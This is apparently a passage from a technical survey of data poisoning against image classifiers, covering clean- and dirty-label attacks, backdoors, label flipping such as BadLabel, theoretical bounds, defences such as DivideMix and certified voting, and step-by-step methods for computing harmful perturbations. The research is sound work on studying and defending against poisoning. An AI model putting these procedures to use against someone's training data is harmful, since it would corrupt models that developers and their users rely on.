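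In the first experiments, Shafahi and colleagues took a network already trained on other pictures and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poison image added to 1,800 ordinary ones. The network misclassified the target every time. Its test accuracy, 99.5% before poisoning, fell by an average of 0.2%, or about two of the 1,099 test images, and the target was presumably one of them.

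The setting favoured the poisoner because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could always fit the poison image exactly. The attack was much harder on a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with all its layers free to change. With a single poison image, the network adjusted its early layers until its internal representation of the poison image was close to those of the other base-class images, while the target's representation stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poison images, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity, and the network classified the target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials.

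Shafahi and colleagues' poisoner alters an image and releases it without a label, so whether the attack is clean-label depends on how someone else later labels the image. Yuan and Wu's data owner alters images that already have labels, so Q = 0 describes what the owner did. Shafahi and colleagues predict that an unsuspecting person would "almost certainly" label CIFAR-10 frogs with a 30% overlay correctly, and their method depends on that prediction.

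### Labels and goals are independent

A poisoning attack can use correct or incorrect labels, and it can aim to cause errors overall or only specific errors the attacker chooses. Researchers have built attacks for all four combinations. For example, Shafahi and colleagues and Fendley and colleagues both describe an early backdoor attack by Gu and colleagues that uses dirty labels to cause chosen errors.

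| | Clean labels | Dirty labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall errors** | Yuan and Wu altered the training images of MNIST and left the labels alone. A five-layer network's test accuracy fell from 96.26% to 1.20%. | Biggio and colleagues added one mislabelled digit to the training set of a support vector machine. Its error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. |
| **Chosen errors** | Shafahi and colleagues added one altered photograph with a correct label. The network misclassified one chosen test image. | Gu and colleagues added mislabelled images carrying a special pattern. The network learned to link the pattern with the wrong label. |

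The numbers in the top row do not show which attack is stronger, because the models and the shares of altered data differ so much. Yuan and Wu expect dirty-label attacks to be easier to construct, since the poisoner can shape the loss through both the labels and the inputs. Kirci and Gursoy report a similar belief about backdoors. They reason that in a clean-label attack, the text already fits its label before the poisoner adds the trigger, so the network needs the trigger less to predict the label.

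### Visibility, knowledge and poisoned share

A visible change can leave a label correct, although people often associate clean-label attacks with invisible changes. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that someone who wants a network to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that already include her. Anyone can see Bob, and the label "Alice" is still correct. Similarly, the worms in Newsome and colleagues' attack carried meaningless strings that anyone inspecting the traffic could see.

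The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes clean-label attacks as far harder to detect than dirty-label ones. This is reasonable for defences that look for mismatches between images and labels, since a clean-label attack produces none. But an inspector can still notice an obvious blur or overlay, so Fendley and colleagues treat clean labels and stealth as separate properties.

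A clean-label attack may still rely on knowledge of the model. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the poisoner knows the network and its weights but not the training data. They justify this by pointing out that many developers build on the same public, pre-trained networks. Chen and colleagues mainly study the case in which the poisoner knows the architecture. Dirty-label poisoning can require much less knowledge. For example, Dahme relabelled trucks as cars, which requires no access to a network.

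The share of training data that is poisoned varies just as widely. Yuan and Wu alter the whole training set by default, because they assume the data's owner is the poisoner. Chen and colleagues' attack typically alters about 1% of the training images, and Shafahi and colleagues needed one image among 1,801. The share depends more on the poisoner's goal than on the labels. Causing a single error only requires moving the classifier's boundary near one image, whereas a generalisation attack has to spoil what the network learns about most images.

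### How much harm correct labels allow

Theorists judge labels by a target function rather than by what a person sees. The target function gives the right label for every possible input, and an attack is clean-label if every example the poisoner supplies agrees with this function. The results below also assume that the target function is one of the learner's candidate rules, so at least one candidate fits all the data.

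In p-tampering, the poisoner gets a chance to replace each training example with probability p, and any replacement must be correctly labelled. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that if a learner can succeed without the attack by choosing any rule that fits the data, it can also succeed under the attack for any p below 1. The examples the poisoner had no chance to replace are still an ordinary random sample, and a rule that fits the whole training set must fit them too. With 10,000 examples and p = 0.8, the learner has roughly the guarantee it would get from 2,000 unaltered examples. Wrong labels are far more destructive. In a two-class problem, a poisoner who sets every label by tossing a coin changes only about half of them, but the labels then carry no information about the examples.

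The result assumes that the poisoner can replace only randomly chosen examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues also considered a poisoner who looks at each example first and may replace up to a share p of them. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs, and the learner knows that the first 19 belong to class 0 but doesn't know the class of the twentieth. The poisoner replaces every copy of the twentieth input with a correctly labelled copy of the nineteenth. This changes about 5% of the training set, so a poisoner allowed to replace 10% can do it. Every label is still correct, but the learner never sees the twentieth input and can only guess its class, however much data it collects. A wrong guess lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

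Chosen errors are easier to cause. Let μ be the chance, over random training sets, that the learner gets a particular test example wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues give a p-tampering attack that raises this chance by p/(1 − p + pμ) times the variance of the outcome, which is μ(1 − μ) when the answer is simply right or wrong. The new chance works out as

μ / (1 − p + pμ)

If μ is 10% and p is one half, the chance of an error rises to about 18%. The attack works against any learner, provided that μ is not zero to begin with.

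Blum and colleagues show how a poisoner can choose where a learner errs without raising its overall error rate. Their poisoner sees the training set and the test example, and may add any number of correctly labelled examples. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all are negative. The learner labels one interval positive and, if it has seen no positive examples, picks the longest gap between the negative ones. With training examples at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, there are five gaps of length 0.2, and the learner will wrongly label one of them positive. A poisoner who wants an error at 0.5 adds negative examples at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The only gap of length 0.2 left is the one from 0.4 to 0.6, so the learner gets 0.5 wrong, though it still mislabels a fifth of all inputs, as before.

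A learner that picks the smallest interval consistent with the data would be safe here because it would predict no positives. But Blum and colleagues prove that for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, no learner can reliably keep the share of attackable inputs small unless there is a gap between the classes. Even with a gap, the number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

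Overall error is easier to protect. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) let the poisoner see n clean examples and then add any number of correctly labelled ones. Every label agrees with the true rule, so the added examples cannot count against it. Any learner that fits all the data still has an expected error of at most order (d/n) log(n/d). Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the learner's candidate rules can label in every possible combination, which is 2 for intervals on a line.

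The best learners for clean data have an error of order d/n, but Larsen and colleagues found that correct additions could remove this advantage from every known learner that has it. For one of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, the additions could raise the expected error to 25% even with a VC dimension of 1. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026) reports that Mehrotra has since proved that, for any VC dimension of 2 or more, there are problems on which no learner can avoid an extra logarithmic factor in its error. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this factor is about 8, ignoring constants. Johny also shows that correct additions cannot hurt a learner if they can only shrink the set of inputs it gets wrong, as is the case for the learner that picks the smallest interval.

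The learner can also limit the damage by declining to answer. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes a result by Goel and colleagues for a stream of inputs to which an adversary can add any number of its own. If the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs, the expected number of clean inputs on which it abstains is of order d, however long the stream.

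These limits on overall damage are consistent with Fowl and colleagues' experiment, in which correctly labelled images left ResNet-18 less accurate than guessing. The theorems rely on examples that the poisoner has not altered, and Fowl and colleagues altered every image, so p was 1 and n was 0. The bounds are also of little use for a deep network, even on clean data, because its VC dimension can exceed the number of training images.

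Experiments agree more closely with the theory when some images are left unaltered. Under p-tampering, the learner is guaranteed to do roughly as well as it would if trained on the untouched examples alone (the reduced baseline). When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10's training images, ResNet-18 stayed slightly above that baseline. On this evidence, a clean-label poisoner has to alter nearly all of the training set to severely damage overall accuracy.

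## What wrong labels do to deep networks

Wrong labels can ruin a network even when only 80% of the training set is poisoned, whereas Huang and colleagues' clean-label perturbations did far less harm at that share. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, flipped 80% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and left the images unchanged. PreAct-ResNet18, a close variant of ResNet-18, had a test accuracy of 17.20% at the end of training on this data.

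A label flip replaces an example's label with the label of another class. A poisoner can flip labels at random, choose the flips that do the most harm, or alter the inputs as well.

### Networks can memorise random labels

In random flipping, the poisoner picks a share of the training examples at random and gives each one a random wrong label. The damage depends heavily on the kind of model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped 20% of the labels in a sample of MNIST. The test accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell by less than one percentage point.

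Deep networks can memorise random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A small version of the Inception network learned all of the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes.

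The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 this is 103,072 weights, and their small Inception network had about 1.65 million. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result still puzzles theorists. Training error was low even with random labels, which contradicts the classical explanation for good test accuracy, that a network can in effect represent only simple rules.

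In their survey, Zhao and colleagues conclude from this experiment that deep models are "highly susceptible" to label flipping. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because when every label is random there is nothing to learn and any classifier would end up guessing. Measuring susceptibility requires leaving some correct labels in the data.

### Why networks tolerate so much random noise

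In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept every correctly labelled example and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a four-layer convolutional network still labelled 91% of MNIST's test digits correctly. A 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with 10 random labels for each correct one. An 18-layer network trained on ImageNet with 5 random labels for each correct one had the correct answer among its top five guesses for 70% of test images.

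Random labels do little harm in these experiments because they pull the network in all directions at once. If there are α random labels for each correct one and m classes, the average loss over a very large batch is proportional to

−log p(correct label) − (α/m) × (sum of log p over all m labels)

The first term is smallest when the network gives the correct label a probability of 1, and the second when it gives every label the same probability. Their sum is smallest when the correct label has a probability of (1 + α/m)/(1 + α). With ten classes and α = 10, this is 18.2%, against 9.1% for each of the other labels, so the network's top prediction is still correct, although its confidence is low.

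In a small batch the random labels do not cancel exactly, and Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made networks more tolerant of them. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by training a small network on the formula, accuracy did not fall as α rose.

The two sets of experiments differ most in how many correct labels remain. Flipping 80% of CIFAR-10's labels leaves the correct label on 20% of the images and each wrong label on about 9%, nearly the same mixture as in the experiment with α = 10. But PreAct-ResNet18 trained on the flipped data never exceeded 43.00% accuracy, while Rolnick and colleagues' network reached 85%. Flipping cut the number of correct labels from 50,000 to 10,000, whereas adding random labels removed none. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings also differed, but Rolnick and colleagues found directly that the number of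 correct labels matters. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels when α was 10 and about 10,000 when α was 50.

Repeating images does not seem to explain the tolerance. Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images with different labels, so a network could not memorise all the labels. They got essentially the same results when they put the random labels on fresh MNIST images.

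The length of training also matters. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, PreAct-ResNet18's accuracy peaked at 79.90% and then fell to 64.79%. Networks usually learn the patterns that most labels support before they memorise the exceptions. A network that can memorise random labels can therefore still tolerate them if enough correct labels remain and training stops in time.

The tolerance has a limit that a poisoner could exploit. Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise on MNIST in which some wrong labels were more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. With ten classes, a poisoner who spreads wrong labels evenly must flip 90% of a class before the correct label loses its lead, but only 50% if every flip goes to the same wrong label. The researchers stress that the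 noise they studied was not adversarial.

### Flips chosen to do the most harm

Trying every combination of label flips to find the most harmful one is impractical even for a tiny dataset, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, used a greedy search instead. They flipped one label, retrained the classifier, measured its loss on held-out data and restored the label. After doing this for every example, they permanently flipped the label that had raised the loss most, then repeated the process with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips this way takes 1,810 training runs, which is manageable for a linear classifier with 100 training examples. The flips multiplied the classifier's error rate by 2.8 on medical data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on handwritten digits.

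For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the first flip alone would take 50,000 training runs. BadLabel needs only one. It keeps a score for every possible label of every image, starting at 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. After each pass through the data, it lowers each score in proportion to the loss that the label would have caused:

new score = old score + step size × log p(label)

It then rescales the scores. If the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.001 for a certain frog, the natural logarithm is about −6.9, so with a step size of 0.1 the score for "truck" drops by 0.69. After 120 passes, the poisoner finds the images with the lowest scores and gives each one its lowest-scoring label. These tend to be images that the network classified easily, and their new labels are ones it rated extremely unlikely.

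Zhang, Song and colleagues compared these flips with random ones on CIFAR-10. The table gives PreAct-ResNet18's test accuracy after ordinary training.

| Share of labels flipped | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, best point in training | 85.21% | 79.90% | 69.79% | 43.00% |
| Random flips, end of training | 82.55% | 64.79% | 41.43% | 17.20% |
| BadLabel, best point in training | 76.76% | 58.79% | 39.64% | 17.80% |
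| BadLabel, end of training | 75.31% | 55.72% | 35.66% | 13.44% |

By the end of training, BadLabel lowers accuracy by only 4 to 9 points more than random flips do. When accuracy is at its peak during training, the difference is much larger, up to 30 points. BadLabel's main effect is therefore to remove the benefit of stopping early. Networks memorise random wrong labels late because they are scattered exceptions. BadLabel's wrong labels fall on clusters of similar images, and the researchers observed that networks learned them before the correct ones.

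The poisoner had an advantage in these experiments because the surrogate had the same architecture as the trained network. The trainer had an advantage too, because the "best point" is the one with the highest test accuracy, which a real trainer could only estimate from a trusted validation set.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers a poisoner with more information. Several workers process parts of each batch, and a server combines their results. The poisoner controls the labels in one part, sees the network's current weights, and chooses new flips in every round. For each example, it calculates how far each possible label would turn the next training step away from the direction that correct labels would give. It then makes the most effective flips until it reaches its limit. For a linear classifier whose server takes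 a plain average, this is provably the best choice for a single step, but not necessarily for the whole training run.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, including for a two-layer network. A poisoner who can flip 10% of the labels in half of the data can change 5% of all labels, as can one who can flip half of the labels in 10% of the data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that the first often did more damage, because they had more labels to choose from. The method requires seeing the weights during training, so the result applies mainly to shared training.

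### Changing inputs and labels together

A poisoner who controls both the image and the label of a training example can choose a wrong label and then adjust the image to make that label more harmful. Biggio and colleagues did this to support vector machines. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) extends the method to neural networks. The poisoner fixes one example's label, trains a network on the data for a limited number of steps, and measures the loss on held-out examples. The poisoner then runs the training steps in reverse, recovering the earlier weights from the later ones and adding up each pixel's influence on that loss. Finally, the poisoner moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, clips any values outside the allowed range, and repeats the procedure.

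Running the steps backwards saves the poisoner from storing every intermediate set of weights, but each adjustment still requires a training run. The search also covers only the image, so the poisoner would have to repeat the search for every class to find the best combination of image and label.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, showed that a small number of such examples can ruin training. Their poisoner sees the weights at every step and adds new examples to every batch. It first works out a harmful change to the weights, then searches for labelled images whose gradient would produce something close to it. When 1% of each batch was poison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to the level of guessing in three of four runs.

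The attack was much weaker against Adam, a common training method that rescales each update. The best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3% with 1% poison, and to 62.1% with 20%. Bouaziz and colleagues also varied which images the poisoner could use, allowing any numbers as pixel values, only valid pixel values, or only images very close to real ones. The attack did less harm as the restrictions tightened.

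### Are dirty-label attacks easier?

Yuan and Wu expect dirty-label attacks to be easier because the poisoner can change the labels as well as the inputs. Let A be the set of attacks that change only the inputs, and let B be the set that combines the same input changes with any choice of labels. B includes attacks that keep the original labels, so every attack in A is also in B. The most harmful attack in B is therefore at least as harmful as the most harmful one in A.

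This holds for any network and dataset if the poisoned share and the perturbation limit are the same in both cases. But it applies only to the best possible attacks, which nobody knows how to find for a deep network. A larger set can be harder to search, so a practical method might find a weaker attack in B than another method finds in A.

The argument fails for a poisoner who can change only labels, because neither A nor the set of label-only changes contains the other. In the toy classifier example, the night photographs have brightness 10, 20 and 30, the day photographs have brightness 70, 80 and 90, and the classifier assigns each photograph to the class with the nearer average. Suppose the poisoner can tamper only with the photograph of brightness 90, and can brighten it by at most 160.

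- If the poisoner only changes its label to "night", the averages become 37.5 and 75. The threshold moves from 50 to 56.25, and the classifier still labels all six original photographs correctly.
- If the poisoner only brightens it to 250, the day average rises to about 133 and the threshold to about 77. The classifier now mistakes the day photograph of brightness 70 for night.
- If the poisoner does both, the night average is 77.5 and the day average is 75. The classifier now treats darker photographs as day and brighter ones as night, and gets five of the six wrong.

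Here the clean-label attack does more harm than the label-only attack, and the joint attack does far more than either. On CIFAR-10, which of the first two does more harm depends on how much of the training data is poisoned and how the wrong labels are chosen. When 80% was poisoned, random label flips did much more damage than clean-label perturbations. When all of it was poisoned, Fowl and colleagues' correctly labelled images pushed accuracy below chance, whereas wholly random labels leave it at chance. But a poisoner who controls every label could instead relabel every cat "dog", every dog "frog" and so on, which should bring accuracy close to zero.

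The larger set also doesn't help the poisoner avoid notice. The formula measures the harm done by the data as delivered, but a trainer may inspect the data before using it. If the trainer discards every example whose label looks wrong to a person, only attacks with acceptable labels survive, and the freedom to change labels gives the poisoner no advantage. Checking overall accuracy is a much weaker safeguard, since Dahme's 48 relabelled trucks left it unchanged.

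Dirty-label attacks are easier to carry out than clean-label ones, because randomly flipping labels takes no computation and does serious damage when a large share of labels is flipped. But the wrong labels are evidence that a trainer can look for.

### Finding and repairing wrong labels

Comparing an example's label with the labels of similar examples can reveal that it is wrong. Paudice and colleagues looked up each training example's nearest neighbours and, if at least half of them shared a label, gave the example that label. After the poisoner had flipped 20% of the labels, this relabelling brought the error rate back to about its original level on the medical and spam data, and close to it on the digits. When there was no attack, it slightly raised the error rate because it changed some correct labels.

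These tests used linear classifiers and 100 training examples, and the trainer needed some trusted data to choose the number of neighbours. BadLabel would probably be harder to repair this way because its wrong labels form clusters, so an image's neighbours may all have the same wrong label.

Methods designed for deep networks often use the loss instead. If a network learns the correct labels first, examples that still have a high loss after a few passes are probably mislabelled. DivideMix, for instance, splits the examples by loss, discards the labels of the high-loss group, and continues training with that group's images as unlabelled data. With 40% random label flips on CIFAR-10, it reached 95.08% accuracy, compared with 79.90% for ordinary training.

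BadLabel attacks methods that treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. It makes the network learn the wrong labels first, so these methods may discard correct labels instead. With 60% of the labels flipped, DivideMix reached 28.38% accuracy, about 11 points less than training with no repair.

Zhang, Song and colleagues found another way to tell wrong labels from correct ones. After a few passes, the wrong labels had lower losses, but their losses rose more when the researchers nudged all the labels in a harmful direction. Robust DivideMix, their modified version of DivideMix, uses this difference to select its first group of trusted examples. It reached 76.47% with 60% BadLabel flips. With 80% random flips, however, it scored 61.59%, about 20 points below the original DivideMix.

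A trainer can also limit the damage without finding the wrong labels. A certified bound is a proof that a particular prediction would stay the same if the poisoner flipped any labels, up to a given number. One method splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. A single flip affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 600 of 1,000 classifiers vote "cat" and the runner-up, "dog", gets 239, then 180 flips cannot change the result.

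This calculation makes the worst-case assumption that one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many flips each classifier could withstand. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the median guarantee for correctly classified images was 219 flips with 10 classifiers, compared with 173 flips with 1,000 classifiers. For a single classifier trained on all the data, they could still certify some correct predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

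The proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used a network with no nonlinear activation, which can compute only linear functions of its inputs. Those inputs were features that another network had learned without labels. The result is therefore far from a guarantee for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained directly on labelled images.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained guarantees from a different kind of vote. They considered every way of randomly flipping some of the training labels and calculated which prediction most of the resulting classifiers would make. If the majority is large enough, a few more flips cannot overturn it. The classifiers are linear, so the researchers could bound the size of the majority without training every classifier. On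 CIFAR-10, half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also protects against clean-label attacks. They argue that altering an image until its features no longer match its label is theoretically equivalent to changing the label. But their proof is based on the number of changed labels and assumes that the training inputs stay fixed. Clean-label attacks alter those inputs, so the guarantee does not cover them as it stands.

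## How clean-label perturbations are computed

A clean-label poisoner can change only the inputs, and computing the most harmful changes exactly would require differentiating through a whole training run. Practical methods avoid this. Some alternate short periods of training with small changes to the images, some use a network with fixed weights, one replaces the training run with a formula, and a few use no network at all.

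### A network that generates the noise

Deep Confuse, which Feng and colleagues published in 2019, uses two networks. One is an ordinary classifier. The other is a generator, which takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Hapuarachchi and Xiong write the objective as a two-level problem:

choose ξ to maximise L(f(X; θ*), Y)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(f(X + g(X; ξ); θ), Y)

Here g is the generator and ξ its weights. The poisoner alternates between updating the classifier's weights to lower the classifier's loss on the perturbed images and updating the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss on the same images without the perturbations. The loss on the unperturbed images depends on the generator only through the classifier's weights, so its gradient still has to pass back through some of the classifier's training, but alternating keeps the number of training steps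 small.

With Deep Confuse, the poisoner adjusts the weights of one generator network instead of more than 150 million colour values, and the trained generator can perturb images it was not trained on. But two networks trained in opposite directions may never converge, and Yuan and Wu report that Deep Confuse has trouble doing so and needs five to seven days to produce perturbations for CIFAR-10. In their tests, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.92% to 41.10% and DenseNet-121's from 92.71% to 54.99%. It was much less effective on larger photographs from a two-class subset of ImageNet (bulbuls and jellyfish), where ResNet-18 still reached 92.80% and the perturbations left visible artefacts.

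### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues made the problem easier in 2021 by no longer trying to maximise the loss on unaltered data. Their objective has the surrogate and the perturbations working in the same direction:

choose θ and P to minimise L(f(X + P; θ), Y)

Suppose the surrogate gives a picture of a frog a 40% probability of being a frog, which is a loss of 0.92. If a perturbation raises the probability to 99%, the loss falls to 0.01, and the picture gives the network almost nothing left to correct. Huang and colleagues call such perturbations error-minimising noise. On CIFAR-10 they compute it as follows:

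1. Train the surrogate on the perturbed images for ten batches.
2. Update the perturbation of every image with 20 projected gradient steps that lower the loss. Each step moves a colour value by a tenth of the limit.
3. Stop if the surrogate mislabels fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. Otherwise return to step 1.

The surrogate must reportedly get only limited training between updates, presumably because one that had already learned to recognise frogs would have a low loss without any perturbation, leaving little to minimise.

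In the per-class form, all images with the same label share one perturbation, so CIFAR-10 needs ten perturbations instead of 50,000. The poisoner takes the images of a class one at a time, adds the current perturbation, updates it with a single gradient step, and uses the updated version on the next image. Huang and colleagues used only 20% of the training images to compute this noise and then added it to all of them. Computing the noise took about 10% of the time needed to train a network normally, compared with 60% for the per-image form.

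Per-class noise was also stronger than per-image noise. VGG-11, an older convolutional network, reached 29.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with per-image noise and 16.93% with per-class noise. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1%, ResNet-18 reached 14.81% with per-image noise and 3.95% with per-class noise. However, per-class noise is easier to discover because the same pattern appears in thousands of pictures.

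A dataset's owner can compute the per-class noise on images from another dataset. Huang and colleagues matched each CIFAR-10 class with a similar ImageNet class, such as hummingbird for bird and zebra for horse, and computed the noise on ImageNet photographs that had been scaled down. When they added this noise to CIFAR-10, the accuracy of three different networks fell to around 10%, although the networks learned something useful in the first pass through the data.

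A network trained on a face dataset with noise added to every photograph was little better than guessing at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. It rated a random matching pair as more alike than a random non-matching pair 53% of the time, compared with 99.75% when trained without the noise.

### Error-maximising noise

Fowl and colleagues, also in 2021, removed the training run from the calculation altogether. They trained a surrogate on unaltered images for 40 passes, fixed its weights at the resulting values θc, and altered each training image to raise the surrogate's loss:

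choose P to maximise L(f(X + P; θc), Y)

This is the standard evasion attack, applied to training images instead of test images. The perturbation for one image does not depend on the others, so a social media company could process photographs as they arrive. Huang and colleagues' procedure, in contrast, keeps updating the surrogate and all the perturbations together.

The version above is untargeted, because any increase in the loss will do. In the class-targeted version, the poisoner picks a wrong class for each correct one and moves the images towards it:

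choose P to minimise L(f(X + P; θc), s(Y))

The function s replaces each label with another. Fowl and colleagues moved every label three places down the list of classes, so they altered airplanes to look like cats to the surrogate, cats to look like frogs, and frogs to look like trucks. The attacker uses s only to compute the perturbations, and the trainer still receives the airplanes labelled "airplane".

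On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the untargeted and class-targeted versions were about equally strong. ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 6.25% when trained on the untargeted version and 7.25% when trained on the class-targeted one. With half that limit, the class-targeted version was clearly stronger, lowering accuracy to 23.79%, compared with 40.14% for the untargeted version. The difference was larger on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 classes. There, ResNet-18 reached 66.56% when trained on unaltered data, 36.63% with untargeted noise and 1.45% with class-targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise moves many images towards the same few classes. A pattern shared by images with many different labels does not help to predict the label, so the network does not learn to use it.

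The choice of surrogate matters too. ResNet-18's accuracy was 18.53% with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 10.05% with a small convolutional network. A surrogate trained to resist altered inputs was ineffective, leaving accuracy at 81.79%.

Estimates of the computation required vary widely. Fowl and colleagues needed about six hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10, including training the surrogate. They say that using a pre-trained surrogate and only one random starting point would cut this to about an eighth.

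Self-Ensemble Protection, a related method from 2022, replaces the single surrogate with several snapshots saved during one training run. When Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 8.94%.

### A formula that replaces training

Yuan and Wu kept the two-level problem but solved the lower level with a formula. They presented their Neural Tangent Generalization Attack at the ICML conference in 2021, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong date it to 2018. The formula comes from the theory of very wide networks. As a network gets wider, training needs to change each weight less, and the output becomes nearly a linear function of the weights around their random starting values θ₀:

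f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A training step on one image also shifts the prediction for every other image, and the size of the shift depends on how far the gradients of the two images overlap:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. It acts as a similarity score between two images, and a high score means that training on one strongly affects the prediction for the other. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the network's width goes to infinity, the kernel stops depending on the particular starting weights and stays constant during training.

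Let K be the table of scores between all pairs of training images, and let u be the network's predictions for those images. If the loss is the squared error and the training steps are small, gradient descent with step size η changes the predictions at the rate

du/dt = −ηK(u − Y)

Averaged over random starting weights, the predictions begin at zero, so the solution is

u(t) = (I − e^(−ηKt))Y

where I is the identity matrix. The predictions start at 0 and approach the labels Y. The poisoner wants to know the predictions u′ for the held-out images X′. Let K′ be the table of scores between held-out and training images. The held-out predictions change at the rate −ηK′(u − Y), and substituting the solution for u turns this into ηK′e^(−ηKt)Y. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives

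u′(t) = K′K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))Y

The right-hand side contains no weights and no training loop. It depends on the training images only through K and K′, which the poisoner can recompute for the altered images X + P. The two-level problem becomes a single one:

choose P to maximise L(K′K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))Y, Y′)

Yuan and Wu solve it with ten projected gradient steps.

Suppose, for example, that the training set is one cat, labelled +1, and one dog, labelled −1. Each image has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. A held-out cat has a score of 0.6 with the training cat and 0.2 with the training dog, so after long training its prediction is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is positive and therefore "cat". Now suppose the poisoner alters the two training images so that these scores become 0.3 and 0.5, while K stays the same and both labels remain correct. The prediction becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and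 the network misclassifies the held-out cat as a dog.

#### The time parameter t

In the small case, t only scales the prediction, but a network trained on real images learns some patterns much faster than others. By time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of a pattern, where λ is an eigenvalue of K that measures how strongly the training images share the pattern. At t = 1, this fraction is 63% if ηλ is 1 and 0.1% if ηλ is 0.001. Setting t low therefore concentrates the attack on the patterns a network learns first. Yuan and Wu found that low values gave smoother, simpler-looking perturbations.

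The table gives their black-box results on CIFAR-10, with a very wide convolutional network as the surrogate. The plain network has five fully connected layers.

| Trained network | Unaltered data | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 | t = 4,096 | t = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain five-layer | 49.57% | 28.84% | 28.81% | 29.00% | 26.51% | 25.20% | 33.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.92% | 34.74% | 33.29% | 34.92% | 44.75% | 52.51% | 81.45% |
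| DenseNet-121 | 92.71% | 43.54% | 37.79% | 40.02% | 50.17% | 59.57% | 83.16% |

The best value of t was 8 for the two convolutional networks and 4,096 for the plain one. Yuan and Wu believe this is because convolutional networks learn more efficiently from images. A low value is the safer guess for a poisoner who does not know the network. Using 8 instead of 4,096 weakens the attack on the plain network by less than 4 points, while the opposite choice weakens the attack on ResNet-18 by 19 points.

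The surrogate did not need to resemble the trained network closely. Perturbations from a fully connected surrogate lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 36.53% at best. Yuan and Wu offer two reasons why the perturbations transfer. First, the formula describes the average of infinitely many networks with different starting weights, so the perturbations are not fitted to any one of them. Second, they measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the training images and found that the loss was smoother for wider networks, which should help gradient steps find changes that work on other networks.

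#### The block size b

The formula uses the inverse and the exponential of K, and the poisoner has to pass gradients back through both calculations. For 50,000 images K has 2.5 billion entries, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks and solve the problem for each block as though it were the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 they used blocks of 4,000 images, and the computation took about five hours.

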